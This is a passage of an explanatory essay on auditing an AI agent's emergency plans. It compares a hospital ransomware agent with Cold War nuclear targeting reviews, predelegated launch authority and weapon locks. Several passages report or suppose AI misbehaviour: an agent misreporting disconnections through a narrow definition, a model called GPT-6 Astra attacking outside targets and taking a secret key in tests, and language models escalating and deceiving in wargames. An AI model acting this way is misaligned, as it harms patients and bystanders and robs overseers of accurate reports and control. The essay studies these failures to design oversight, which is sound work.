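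When both audits find plans, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose the first audit finds six unreported plans and the second finds five, three of which the first had also found. The second audit found half of the first audit's plans, which suggests that it finds about half of all plans. Since it found five, there would be about ten in total. The two audits found eight different plans between them, so about two would still be missing. If both audits tend to overlook the same plans, more are missing than this estimate suggests.

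## Judging a plan once it is found

Suppose an audit finds the hospital agent's ransomware plan. If the agent detects signs of an attack, it will cut all six of the group's sites off from the network, revoke staff logins and disable an outside server. The managers have to decide whether to keep, shrink or delete the plan. The agent probably has a plausible reason for every step, so reading its reasons won't be enough to decide.

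The managers can examine the plan in four steps:

1. Trace every action to an instruction. If no instruction supports an action, the managers either authorise it themselves or remove it.
2. Check the assumptions, meaning the numbers and definitions that turn an instruction into a particular amount of action.
3. Estimate the full consequences, including harm that the planner did not count.
4. Compare the plan with doing less, including doing nothing until a person has had time to look.

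The Pentagon did much of this for the SIOP between 1989 and 1991, almost thirty years after the first version took effect. The review is a useful model because the reviewers found a great deal, and because some of the excess they found survived.

### Who asked for the review

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and Joint Chiefs Chairman Colin Powell started the review in November 1989. It ended in May 1991, according to GAO.

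Accounts differ over whose idea it was. In *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* (1991), the Los Angeles Times credited military leaders and quoted a former senior military official who said the country's long-range nuclear forces had "taken on a life of their own". General Lee Butler had pushed for reform as head of the Joint Chiefs' strategic plans directorate, before he took command of SAC in January 1991. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, also dates Butler's interest in the targeting plan to his time on the Joint Staff.

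Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb* (2020) gives civilian officials a leading part, especially Franklin Miller of the Pentagon. Kaplan writes that officers on the Joint Staff fiercely resisted Miller. Tannenwald (2020), reviewing the book in *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, considers the story of Miller's group one of its most valuable, but adds that Kaplan clearly sympathizes with the civilians.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Military leaders could have asked for a review that civilians then carried out, and the Los Angeles Times described the team as a small group of senior Pentagon civilians. Butler also wanted change, while other officers on the Joint Staff fought it. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2011), a guide to a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, describes both civilian and military officials in the 1980s as worried that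 targeting was out of control, and dates a first round of reform to 1985–1988. Most likely, civilians had been pressing for years and the support of Cheney, Powell and Butler finally got them the access they needed.

Even General Lee Butler had not seen the whole nuclear war plan when he argued for changing it. In *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, he recalled that he got full access for the first time in 30 years on his first day in charge of Strategic Air Command.

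### From the guidance down to the targets

According to GAO, the target staff already gave civilian officials a summary presentation of each new plan, which the officials reviewed for compliance with the guidance. Officials could tell from a summary that the plan contained the required options, but not whether each weapon in those options had a sensible purpose.

Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!*, a blog post of extracts from Kaplan's book, gives the fullest description of how Miller's team got past the summaries. Miller began with the directives that secretaries of defense had signed. An informant told him that the planners in Omaha ignored these directives and had fully worked out and rehearsed only the largest option.

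To check this, the team needed to know how Omaha turned directives into targets. The president's thin "Black Book" listed the attack options for a crisis. The planners worked from a much thicker "Blue Book", which contained the formulas for matching weapons to targets and the assumptions behind them. An officer from the target staff, on a two-year posting to Miller's office, gave him a copy of the Blue Book. Some people suspected that Omaha had sent the officer partly to keep an eye on Miller.

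With the manual and Cheney's authority, the team started from an empty list and examined the plan target by target. They asked whether the guidance required destroying each place and, if so, how many weapons that would take. Specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency told them how the Soviet military used particular sites. The team also plotted every target on a large map, with a circle for the area each weapon would destroy. Klinger, who worked with Miller, drew a 50-mile circle around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it.

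Some of the worst problems were in the definitions. Every defense secretary since McNamara had ordered an option that spared cities. The planners' version spared 24 "urban areas" and left many other large cities on the target list. They defined an urban area as the circle in which 95% of a city's people lived, so they could still strike factories and government buildings outside the circle. An official who checked only whether the plan had a no-cities option would have missed these problems.

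The limited options had a similar flaw. The smallest would have launched nearly 1,000 missiles. Miller asked an intelligence analyst how many incoming missiles Soviet radar operators could tell apart, and the analyst said 200. Any limited attack larger than that would look the same as a total one. Every option also included bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, because each part of the force wanted a role. The bombers would still have been dropping weapons hours after the first missiles landed, which would have made the attack look even less limited.

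Other excesses came from rules that planners had applied without asking what they achieved:

- The plan aimed 17 weapons at and around Tiksi, an Arctic airfield where Soviet bombers might land after attacking the United States. The weather made it unusable for more than half the year.
- To stop the Soviet Union from making tanks, the planners targeted the tank factory, the steel mill that supplied it, the plant that processed the ore and the mine.
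- They assigned 725 weapons to the transport network by picking railway yards above a certain capacity and railway bridges above a certain length. The military did not use some of these at all, and the planners left road bridges alone.

The Los Angeles Times reported similar findings from its own sources, who said that planners had targeted unmanned reserve command posts and spare airstrips, and had followed rules that assigned four or more weapons to one underground command centre. A former senior Pentagon official complained to the newspaper that planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole".

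A 1960 rule explains much of this. Because the Navy feared that the Air Force would use the SIOP to control its budget, the rule barred the target staff from considering how many weapons the country needed, or even analysing whether a given attack would be militarily effective. The staff took all the weapons assigned to the plan and found targets for them. Tannenwald recounts that in 1990 General Jack Chain, who commanded SAC, justified a force of 10,000 weapons to Congress by pointing to a list of 10,000 targets. That argument is circular if the planners had looked for targets because they had the weapons.

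According to the extracts on Energy Skeptic, the team cut the number of weapons the plan required from about 12,000 to 5,888. Later changes, including the removal of targets in Eastern Europe, brought it down to 3,500. The figure of 5,888 reflected several compromises. The START arms treaty of July 1991, which would allow 6,000 warheads, may have influenced where the team stopped.

A language-model agent has no Blue Book for an officer to hand over. The hospital managers can ask for the agent's rules, but they should also infer them from how it responds to simulated attacks. If the agent isolates two sites when 49 machines are infected but six when 50 are, the managers have found a threshold that someone needs to justify.

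### How many targets were there?

Published figures for the number of targets vary widely. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen, 2001) uses declassified military studies to trace a long decline that began before the formal review. Butler gave a larger figure for 1991 in two talks, and the other numbers come from the accounts above.

| Source | Date | Targets | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kristensen | Mid-1980s | About 16,000 | Not given |
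| Chain, in Tannenwald's review | 1990 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Butler | January 1991 | 12,500 | About 10,000 |
| Los Angeles Times | Before the 1991 cuts | About 8,500 | About 12,000 |
| Kristensen | 1991, after internal reviews | About 7,000 | Not given |

The newspaper's figures fit Kristensen's well. The newspaper reported that the review would delete well over 1,000 targets, perhaps more than 2,000, leaving roughly 6,500 to 7,500. The fall from 16,000 includes several years of earlier work, so the newspaper described only the last stage.

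Butler's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. He may have included candidate targets that were no longer in the plan, or counted places more than once because they appeared in several options. He may also have misremembered, although he repeated the number in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, where he said he had examined every target over three years. Only the classified plan could show which explanation is right.

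Some people also use "target" to mean an installation, while others count aim points or warheads. A 1991 SAC study allowed 20 warheads for every 8 aim points. Kristensen calculated that, at that rate, 6,000 warheads would cover 2,400 aim points and between 2,500 and 3,500 installations. The hospital managers could be confused in the same way if their agent reports that a plan affects "three systems", since one of those systems might serve 400 beds.

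Only some of the deletions are evidence of bad planning. About 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern Europe, where Soviet forces were leaving and the countries were no longer enemies. Those targets may have been reasonable when the planners chose them. The reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts are better evidence of excess because they were doubtful targets from the start.

### The arithmetic of excess

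The planners' main measure was damage expectancy, for which GAO gives the formula:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The probability of arrival is the chance that a weapon survives until launch, works properly and gets past the defences. The probability of damage depends on the weapon's power and accuracy, the height of the explosion and the hardness of the target.

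If a weapon has a 0.75 probability of arrival and a 0.80 probability of damage, its damage expectancy is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, meaning it has a 60% chance of doing the required damage. In the other 40% of cases, the target might suffer anything from slightly too little damage to none.

Adding weapons raises the chance of success, as it did for delivery in SIOP-62. If each weapon independently has a 60% chance of success, two give 84% and three give about 94%, so a planner who must reach 90% needs three. The second weapon adds 24 percentage points and the third adds fewer than 10. Somebody should ask whether that last gain is worth another nuclear explosion, but the 90% requirement gives the planner no reason to.

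Cautious estimates make the problem worse. GAO found that planners tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. In the invented example below, a planner lowers each of four estimates by only five percentage points.

| | Best estimates | Cautious estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon survives until launch | 95% | 90% |
| Weapon works | 95% | 90% |
| Weapon gets past defences | 95% | 90% |
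| Weapon damages the target enough | 90% | 85% |
| Damage expectancy of one weapon | 77% | 62% |
| Weapons needed for 90% | 2 | 3 |
| Weapons needed for 95% | 3 | 4 |

The small reductions multiply, so a target that needs two weapons under the best estimates needs three under the cautious ones. If someone higher up also raises the requirement from 90% to 95%, the target needs four. Across 1,000 targets, the total rises from 2,000 weapons to 4,000, although no single decision looks extravagant.

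Estimates can also change when the things they describe have not. American intelligence revised its estimates of how hard some Soviet targets were several times, and only one revision followed work by the Soviets to strengthen them. GAO noted that a higher estimate of hardness lowers damage expectancy, which can lead the military to ask for more or better weapons.

The most extreme case was a missile-defence site near Moscow, which the SIOP targeted with 69 warheads. According to the extracts on Energy Skeptic, the guidance required near-total certainty of destroying the site, while SAC's intelligence officers believed that each Soviet interceptor was very likely to shoot down a warhead. The real inputs are secret, but if each warhead had a 5% chance of success and the requirement were 97%, the same arithmetic would call for 69 warheads. That calculation would ignore the fact that a defender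 eventually runs out of interceptors.

Miller's team thought 69 was absurd, yet all 69 were still in the plan when the review ended. Western inspectors later found that the defences could not have stopped even one warhead. The team had corrected many choices made by the planners in Omaha, but this excess came from the guidance and the intelligence estimate, so an audit has to be able to challenge those too.

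Some caution is reasonable because a missile that survives an attack can destroy a city, and weapons do not always fail independently. In 1990 the Air Force took all its short-range attack missiles off alert bombers because of doubts about the safety of their ageing warheads. A plan that relied on three missiles of that type for one target would have lost all three. Planners sometimes covered an important target with different kinds of weapon, which protects against shared failures better than adding more of the same kind.

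A better approach is to use a best estimate for every input and then add a single safety margin at the end. The principal can see that margin and argue about its size, which is nearly impossible when planners have spread it across a dozen estimates.

### What the measures left out

A plan can also look less destructive than it is because the planners' measure omits some of the damage. Nuclear planners, for example, left out fire, according to research by Lynn Eden that Ellsberg cited. For almost all strategic nuclear weapons, he wrote, fire would do damage out to between two and five times the radius of the blast damage, so the burned area would be 4 to 25 times as large as the blast area. Deaths would not rise by the same factor, because people are not spread evenly, but Ellsberg thought that counting fire would at least double the death estimate that Kennedy's White House received.

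Eden traces the habit of measuring damage by blast to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. The habit had some logic, because fire depends on weather and on what there is to burn, and a planner who must guarantee that a target is destroyed should not rely on an effect that may not occur. But a leader who wants to know how many people will die needs to know the likely effects as well as the guaranteed ones. Rough estimates of fire were possible by 1952, when RAND analysts expected a five-megaton bomb on a city to cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion, according to a study in Burr's collection of documents.

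Leaving out fire probably made the plan larger as well as making it look less deadly. If blast alone gives a 0.80 probability of damage and fire would raise it to 0.95, the damage expectancy of the weapon in the earlier example rises from 60% to 71%. Two weapons then give about 92%, which meets a 90% requirement, so the third is unnecessary.

Sources differ on what else the planners omitted. Ellsberg wrote that their estimates of deaths covered blast and fallout. The extracts from Kaplan describe planners in the 1980s who counted only blast, leaving out fallout, heat and smoke. The practice may have changed over twenty years, or one account may be wrong.

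A measure can also bias a comparison against doing less. In 1993 Strategic Command, SAC's successor, studied how smaller arsenals would perform and applied a "penalty for capability lost". The study found deeper cuts "unjustifiable", which did not surprise Kristensen, since the method counted every reduction against an option and gave little credit for needing less. He also found that the arsenal the command preferred in 1992 essentially became national policy. The 1989–1991 review had removed many weapons from the plan, but the government still depended on the planners to calculate how many were enough.

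### Auditing the hospital plan

When the managers check the hospital agent's three planned actions against their instructions, they find that none is authorized. The mandate forbids any action against other people's computers, so the agent must drop its plan to disable the outside server. The mandate also limits disconnections to two sites, but the plan would disconnect six. Revoking logins would lock out clinical staff, and locking them out requires a written request, which nobody made.

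The managers should check definitions here as well. An agent might count a site as disconnected only when every link is down. It could then cut off a hospital's records, laboratory and telephones, leave one link running and report that it had disconnected no sites.

The audit is worth completing before overseers decide whether to delete the plan, because the agent might have noticed a real danger that the mandate does not allow for.

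The managers can next check the plan's assumptions. They can ask how often the agent's "signs of ransomware" turn out to be something harmless, such as a new backup program that encrypts thousands of files. They can also check whether the agent assumes the fastest spread ever recorded, the slowest response from the duty manager and the failure of every other safeguard, all at once. They can ask the agent for its best estimate of each.

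Some of the actions may also be redundant. Once a site is off the network, a stolen login from that site can do little damage elsewhere, so revoking all the logins there adds little protection, and it also hurts patients. Each hospital might keep local copies of its records for use during network failures, but doctors could not open them without their logins. Neither disconnecting a hospital nor revoking its logins looks disastrous on its own, but doing both would leave a ward without any records.

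The agent's own measure is unlikely to capture the harm to patients. If it counts infected machines, disconnecting everything appears harmless. Doctors should go through the plan hour by hour and say what would happen on the wards. Test results would arrive late, pharmacists could not check allergies, and ambulances might have to take patients further away.

To compare the plan with doing less, the managers need a measure of harm that applies to every option. Suppose they use delayed urgent test results, and each disconnected site delays 12 an hour. If ransomware reaches the whole network, all six sites lose their systems for ten days, which delays 17,280 results. The managers consider three responses:

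- Disconnecting all six sites for eight hours delays 576 results. If the attack is real, there is still a 2% chance that the ransomware gets through everywhere.
- Disconnecting two sites for eight hours delays 192 results and leaves a 10% chance.
- Waiting 15 minutes for the duty manager delays none, but leaves a 50% chance.

Let *r* be the share of alarms that are real attacks, *h* the delays that the response itself causes and *c* the chance that a real attack reaches the whole network. The expected number of delayed results per alarm is

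*h* + *r* × *c* × 17,280

| Response | 1% of alarms are real | 10% are real | 50% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect six sites | 579 | 611 | 749 |
| Disconnect two sites | 209 | 365 | 1,056 |
| Wait for the duty manager | 86 | 864 | 4,320 |

With these invented numbers, waiting is best if fewer than about 3% of alarms are real, disconnecting two sites is best between about 3% and 28%, and disconnecting all six is best above that. So whether the agent's drastic plan is right depends on how reliable its alarm is, which the agent never reported. The managers can estimate this from past logs. If the alarm is nearly always right, they should reconsider their two-site limit.

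The table is also flawed because it counts all delays alike. A late blood match can be fatal for a patient who is bleeding, while another urgent result might wait an hour without harm. The doctors should list the delays that could kill someone and check each option against that list separately, because an option with a low total could still include one of them.

### What AI planners choose in simulated crises

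If the managers want an AI system to draft the smaller alternatives or judge the agent's plan, they would need to know whether such systems seriously consider doing less. Researchers have tested this with wargames, mostly about war between states.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two of the first prominent experiments, which appeared in 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded. Payne objects that such studies usually asked for a single decision or used very simple rewards, so players could not build a reputation or learn about each other. The models tested are also several generations old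 now.

In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros had newer models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, the models showed distinct, consistent styles. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents that punished them for it. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly.

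In Payne's more elaborate nuclear games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were paired as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers to rank them. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and informed only that model.

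No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and Payne found that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them.

Deadlines strongly affected the results. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only 33% of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit. When the two played each other, Claude won all three open-ended games and GPT-5.2 won all three with deadlines. Payne describes one model that seemed passive when it had unlimited time but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

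The models might act differently with real weapons. A model that surrendered would have lost the game, and no model had to live with the consequences. Asking for a signal and an action separately also invited deception. Models may have suspected they were being tested, or imitated the many stories and strategy books in which leaders refuse to back down. No humans played the same games, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more restrained. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

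The sample is also small. A 3–0 record could easily be due to the particular scenarios, and the companies have since released newer models. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so neither human nor machine players can be checked against a real one. Tannenwald notes that this makes all nuclear war planning abstract.

These objections weaken the games as forecasts, but the hospital's managers can easily test the effect of deadlines in a setting closer to their own. They can give copies of their agent the same simulated attack, tell some that they have ten minutes and tell others nothing about time, and compare the plans. They can also require every plan to include a smaller alternative with its estimated harm, and have doctors check the estimate. If the agent always rates the smaller alternative as worse, they should test that judgment on cases where they know the smaller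 response would have been enough.

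## Limiting what a plan may do without a fresh order

After the audit, the agent's plan lets it disconnect up to two sites and no longer includes the step against the outside server. The hospital managers must now decide which steps the agent may take alone at three in the morning and which need a fresh order. A fresh order is one that a person gives after the trigger has occurred, with some knowledge of what is happening.

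### The available limits

A principal can combine several kinds of limit, and each has its own way of failing.

| Limit | Example for the hospital | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The duty manager must agree before a site goes offline | Nobody answers, or the manager agrees without looking |
| Advance authority for named cases | The agent may isolate any computer that is rapidly encrypting shared files | The named case turns out to include events that nobody had in mind |
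| Withholds | The duty manager can order the plan without its steps at the children's hospital | Nobody is available to hold those steps back, or the rest of the plan depends on them |
| Caps on reach and duration | No more than two sites, for no more than 15 minutes | The agent repeats a permitted action until the total is far above the cap |
| Preference for reversible actions | The agent blocks a login instead of deleting the account | The action is reversible but its effects on patients are not |
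| Expiry dates | The authority to disconnect sites lapses after 90 days | People renew it without reading it, or it lapses just before an attack |
| Separate means of action | Another program holds the passwords for the network switches | The agent finds a copy of the passwords, or the other program approves everything |

Some of these failures are easy to prevent once someone has thought of them. The cap on disconnection time should apply to the total, because a 15-minute disconnection that the agent renews 31 times lasts eight hours. An action that is easy to reverse can also have permanent effects. If the agent disables a doctor's login, the managers can restore it in a minute, but they can't undo a wrong dose that the doctor gave without seeing the patient's records.

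Most of these limits can be given to the agent as instructions. Unlike an instruction, withholding the means to act works even if the agent disobeys.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the 1950s, an attack on Washington could have killed the one person entitled to order a nuclear response. President Eisenhower had also suffered a heart attack and a stroke in office. In 1957 he asked for instructions that would let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and nobody could reach him, and he approved a set in 1959. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) used declassified documents to trace these instructions through the next two presidencies.

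There was a good argument for granting this authority in advance, because an enemy would have had more reason to kill the president if doing so would have prevented any response. But advance authority is only as narrow as the condition that activates it, and the president was unreachable much more often than one might expect.

Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command in 1959 and 1960, reported that the commanders could act in a crisis if communications with Washington failed, even if the president was alive and well. Admiral Harry Felt, who led the Pacific command, had passed the same authority down to officers who might lose contact with him in Hawaii. The links from Hawaii to Washington and to the western Pacific each failed about once a day on average.

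If the failures came at random, the chance of at least one during a period in which *n* were expected is

1 − *e*<sup>−*n*</sup>

For one link over a 24-hour crisis, *n* is 1 and the chance is about 63%. For both links over three days, *n* is 6 and the chance is more than 99%. So a communications failure, which was supposed to be rare, was almost certain in any crisis that lasted a few days. Many failures were presumably short, and a sensible officer would have waited for the line to come back. But the instructions relied on that good sense more than anyone in Washington probably realised.

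Ellsberg is the only source here for what Felt did, and he dates Eisenhower's delegation to 1958, a year before the final approval. Later documents partly support his account. In 1968 the Pentagon's instructions to four major commands, including the Pacific, explained how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable. By then Washington had agreed that authority could be passed on in some cases, but this doesn't establish that Felt had permission in 1959.

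Ellsberg says he told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, about both delegations in January 1961. Kennedy kept the instructions in force. In March 1964 Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version, which he understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

The hospital managers might write a similar rule, letting the agent act alone if the duty manager doesn't answer. They should first find out how often that happens. If the duty manager misses one night call in five, the agent will make a fifth of the night-time decisions that the managers thought they had kept for themselves. An attack also makes a missed call more likely, because the hospital's telephones may run over the same network as its records.

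### What Johnson changed in 1968

On 14 October 1968, President Johnson's advisers asked him to revise the instructions, code-named Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the existing version called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible.

Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs agreed. Johnson approved the change the next day, and commanders received briefings on it in early November. Under the new instructions, they could make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

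Strangely, a living president had been able to spare China for six years, because SIOP-63 let him withhold strikes against it. Robert McNamara, who had pressed for that flexibility, reviewed the Furtherance instructions in March 1964 and recommended that Johnson approve them. The government still kept his one observation about them secret when Burr wrote. Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly tell commanders to spare China if only the Soviet Union attacked.

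The withhold existed, but the people most likely to need it in a catastrophe had no instructions to use it. This can easily happen when an organisation keeps its plans and its grants of authority in separate documents. If the hospital managers cut the ransomware plan from six sites to two but leave in place an old rule that lets the agent "take all necessary steps" when nobody answers, that rule could undo the change.

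Secrecy probably delayed the discovery. The instructions were so sensitive that even analysts who wrote top-secret studies on the weaknesses of military communications could not discuss them. Those analysts knew how easily contact could fail and would have been well placed to notice what would follow.

Officials were also unclear about who would take over from the president. Notes from a March 1964 meeting describe power passing from the president to the vice president, and then to McNamara as secretary of defense. The country had no vice president at the time, and the law put the Speaker of the House next in line.

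The evidence for the 1968 change is good but thin. It comes mainly from one record of one meeting, and the released copy of the 1964 instructions is almost entirely blacked out. The record doesn't define a "limited response" or identify the plan that required nuclear weapons against a conventional attack. Burr thinks the plan was more likely the JSCP than the SIOP.

### Locks on weapons

In 1959 Ellsberg saw single-seat fighter-bombers on Okinawa that carried 1.1-megaton bombs and could take off within ten minutes. The pilots and their commanders had rules for when they could use the bombs, but an officer who misread or ignored the rules would still have had a working weapon.

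A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It prevents arming until someone enters the right code, which the people who look after the weapon receive only with the order to use it. Some later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO forces, some of which were on other countries' aircraft.

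The lock limits what a plan can do regardless of what its authors intended or how its holders interpret it. A pilot who believes war has started still can't arm the bomb.

But a lock does not solve the problem Eisenhower faced. If only Washington has the codes, an attack on Washington could still prevent any response. If the regional commanders have them too, the lock restrains junior officers but not the commanders. American missile submarines went without comparable locks until the 1990s, largely because the Navy worried that a submerged crew might lose contact with its superiors.

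A lock is also useless if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whichever account is right, people who think a lock will delay them have a strong motive to bypass it.

For an AI system, the equivalent is a separate program, often called a gate, that holds the passwords and permissions needed to act. The hospital agent could plan anything, but to disconnect a site it would have to send the gate a request. The gate would follow fixed rules and carry out the request only if the site was on a permitted list, the total was within the cap and any required approval had arrived.

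Even clear instructions leave some risk. GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked outside targets even in tests whose instructions ruled out using the internet. A firewall that blocked outside connections would have stopped those attacks too, unless the model found a way through it. Astra also took a secret key in another test, so the hospital would have to make sure the agent couldn't read any spare copy of the gate's passwords.

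In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be much harder than directing them towards a task. This is probably true of rules that exist only as text. A gate makes enforcement easier, because its designers have to list only the permitted actions and can have the gate refuse everything else.

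### How much to trust an alarm

Advance authority depends on the system recognising the named case correctly. Even an accurate detector is often wrong when real attacks are rare.

Suppose the hospital network produces 100,000 alerts, such as an unusual login or a burst of changed files, and one in 1,000 comes from a real attack. The agent examines each alert and raises an alarm for 99% of the real attacks and 1% of the harmless events.

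| | Real attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

There would be about ten false alarms for every real one, because harmless events far outnumber attacks. The managers might have heard that the agent is "99% accurate" and assumed that nearly every alarm was real.

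An automatic response is then worth having only if it does more good in one real attack than harm in ten false alarms. The managers can compare some possible responses using the earlier invented figure of 12 delayed urgent test results per hour for each disconnected site.

| Automatic action | Harm from ten false alarms | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office computer for 15 minutes | Ten people each lose 15 minutes of work | Let the agent act |
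| Disconnect two sites for 15 minutes | 60 delayed results | Let the agent act, then require a decision |
| Disconnect two sites for eight hours | 1,920 delayed results | Require approval |
| Delete every staff account at a site | Ten sets of accounts to rebuild, with wards locked out meanwhile | Require approval and a second opinion |
| Disable somebody else's server | Ten attacks on outsiders | Forbid it |

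A better detector would allow a plan to do more without a fresh order. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.001%, about 99% of alarms would be genuine, which would justify much more automatic action on a hospital network. For a nuclear attack, one false alarm in every hundred alarms would still be intolerable, so improving the detector can't make every action suitable to authorize in advance.

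Requiring a second sign of attack is often easier than building a better detector. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 98 of the 100 attacks would set off both tests, and so would about 10 harmless events. About 91% of alarms would then be genuine. But the tests might not make their mistakes independently. A new backup program might set off both, in which case the second test adds almost nothing.

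Attackers can also exploit false alarms. If they learn that the agent disconnects a site when three machines are infected, they can infect three machines to take the site offline. A cap on the total time that sites spend offline limits this damage, regardless of what the detector reports.

### Switching the rules on and off

The crew of an Aegis ship can limit automatic defence because each package of rules takes effect only when the captain activates it. The authority is therefore temporary and starts only when a person who knows the current situation decides it should.

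If false alarms were equally likely at any hour, a ship that activated its most permissive rules for two hours a day would avoid about 92% of the false alarms that could trigger them. The real benefit is smaller, because captains activate the rules in tense waters, where confusing radar tracks are also more common.

Having people in charge doesn't guarantee a good decision. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order after his crew told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

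The Army's Patriot missile system shows how a switch can fail. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so someone would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire.

In early April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to John Hawley, who studied Patriot's automation for the Army, the officer in charge had ordered the launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the system was set to engage automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Hawley concluded that the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

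The human step the Army had added failed as a limit because the officer who took it thought it meant "prepare", when it actually permitted the software to fire. The hospital managers could make the same mistake with a button marked "resume monitoring" that also released a queue of pending disconnections. They should ask staff to say what they expect each such control to do, then have them use it in a simulated attack.

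### Whether approval is too slow

Critics argue that requiring human approval gives up speed, the main advantage of an automated defence. The fastest intruder on record moved to a second machine in 27 seconds, and a warship may have less time than that to stop a missile. An enemy may also jam communications, so a weapon that has to wait for approval might do nothing when its crew needs it most. These are real drawbacks, and frustrated staff may look for ways around a limit that ignores them.

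Approval also probably does not always work even when people have time to give it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At half an hour per target, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The system has since become faster. The paper cites a book about the programme that gives a figure of 5,000 targets a day, which would require more than 300 reviewers.

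Those staffing figures are only illustrations, since Kane and Chaudhry don't report how long reviewers spent. They worry that a language model's fluent recommendations, with exact coordinates and a ranking, encourage operators to defer to it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September. Research on automated decision aids has found that people under time pressure check the machine's advice less and accept it more. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Shanahan expects a nuclear crisis to make it especially severe.

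One proposal for American law would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It draws partly on laboratory research with drivers of automated cars, who needed several seconds to understand the traffic around them. Five seconds is better than none, but deciding whether a radar track is a friendly aircraft is harder than glancing at a road. The operator in the Tornado case may have had more than five seconds and still made the wrong decision. The proposal also exempts defensive systems that must act without delay, so it would not cover many protective systems.

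A better reply to the speed objection is to separate the part of a response that has to be fast from the part that can wait. A hospital may need to disconnect two sites within seconds, but it can take longer to decide whether to keep them offline all day. The agent can disconnect them for 15 minutes and call the duty manager, who then extends or ends the disconnection.

The figures from the previous section allow a comparison. If 9% of alarms are genuine, the expected numbers of delayed results are:

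| Response | Delayed results per alarm |
|---|---|
| Wait 15 minutes for the duty manager | 779 |
| Disconnect six sites for eight hours | 607 |
| Disconnect two sites for eight hours | 348 |
| Disconnect two sites for 15 minutes, then let the duty manager decide | 179 |

The short disconnection does best because a false alarm delays 6 results instead of 192. This assumes that the manager always answers and can always tell a real attack from a false alarm. If the manager instead approves every extension without looking, the oversight is only apparent, and the figure is 348, the same as if the agent had disconnected the two sites for eight hours on its own authority.

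The managers can test for this by sending the duty manager staged requests, including a few that any careful reader would refuse, and recording how many of those the duty manager approves. If the duty manager approves nine out of ten bad requests, the hospital needs fewer requests, clearer ones or more staff, and it shouldn't describe the current arrangement as human approval.

Some actions, such as launching an interceptor from a ship, can't be done briefly and then reversed. When a threat requires such an action and leaves too little time for a fresh order, the principal can realistically either authorize the action in advance for a narrowly defined case or accept that some attacks will succeed. Admitting this is more honest than giving an operator three seconds to approve a launch. The principal can then concentrate on defining the case well, for example by limiting it to objects above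 a certain speed in an area that friendly aircraft have left.

### What laws and agreements require

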